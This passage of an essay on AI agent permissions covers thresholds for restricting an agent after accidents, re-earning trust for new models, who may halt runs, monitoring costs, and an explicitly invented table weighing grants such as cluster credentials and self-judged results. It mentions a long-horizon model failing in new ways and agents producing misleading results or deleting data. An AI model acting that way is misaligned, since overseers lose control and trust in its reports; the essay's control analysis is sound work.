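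Small accidents need a different rule. Suppose a company makes 1,000 runs a month and accepts an average of one minor accident per 2,000 runs. If it restricts the agent's permissions after any accident, it will do so in 39% of months even when the accident rate stays at the accepted level. If it waits for three accidents in a month, false alarms fall to about 1.4% of months, and it will still react in 88% of months if the accident rate rises tenfold.

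An agent should also go back at least a few stages when it gets a new model, since its clean record only shows how the old model behaved. This applies even if the new model was tested before deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, trained for long tasks, that failed during limited use in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used what it had learned to build new tests. Because OpenAI had started with limited use, few people and systems were exposed.

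Somebody also needs the authority to narrow an agent's permissions. After July, OpenAI wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These people should probably not be the researchers waiting for the results.

### What tighter grants cost

Restrictions slow alignment research as well as the capabilities research that makes it urgent. OpenAI says its new security requirements imposed great costs and delays on frontier research. Its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. If a fixed computing budget had to cover both, agents would do about 17% less work. That reduction is modest compared with the delay of waiting for a person to approve five-minute experiments.

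Nobody has published figures for how much research each grant makes possible, but an invented example shows how a company could compare them. Suppose an agent can prepare 4 experiments an hour and works 8 hours a day on isolated machines. Its daily budget of 100 GPU-hours is enough for 20 experiments, and a researcher has time to approve 24, so compute limits the agent to 20. The losses below use the earlier figures for data deletion and misleading results.

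| Change | Extra experiments a day | Extra expected loss, in days of work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more GPU-hours | 4 | about 0 |
| 8 more hours of running time | 0 | 0.004 |
| No sign-off | 0 | 0.004 |
| Cluster credentials | 0 | 0.16 |
| Agent judges its own results | 0 | 0.8 |
| 100 more GPU-hours and no sign-off | 12 | 0.004 |
| 100 more GPU-hours, 8 more hours and no sign-off | 20 | 0.012 |

Most of the single changes add risk without any benefit, because compute is still the bottleneck. Extra GPU-hours help until the researcher's time runs out. Removing sign-off has no benefit on its own, but it raises the gain from extra compute from 4 experiments to 12. The benefits of grants can therefore depend on one another, just as the risks do, so a company should find out what limits its agents before it widens any grant.

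The table overstates the benefits of some changes. More experiments produce more lucky results, so some of the extra compute has to go to repeat tests. Dropping sign-off also removes a chance to spot a flawed measure before the experiment runs. Delegating credentials or judgment could help far more in other projects, for example if the important data were on the shared cluster or if the researcher spent most of the day reading results. But even if delegating judgment gained 20 experiments a day here, it would add about 67 times as much expected loss as gaining them through the combination in the last row.

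A stronger objection to tight grants is that a company that slows its alignment research while its rivals keep building more capable models may reach the dangerous models with fewer ways to control them. Anthropic similarly argues against binding itself to its industry-wide recommendations, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if the careful ones stopped. The objection has some force, but it supports wide grants only for research that really improves safety, not for letting an agent on a capability project run for two weeks with cluster credentials.

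A company can also choose which work to slow down. When OpenAI moved its paused workloads to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment work. Companies could allocate isolated machines and reviewers' time in the same way. Alignment agents would then get large compute budgets early, while people kept control of the conclusions, and capability research would wait for what was left. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* describes a similar goal, with an automated researcher helping with alignment and people remaining part of the process by which AI improves itself.
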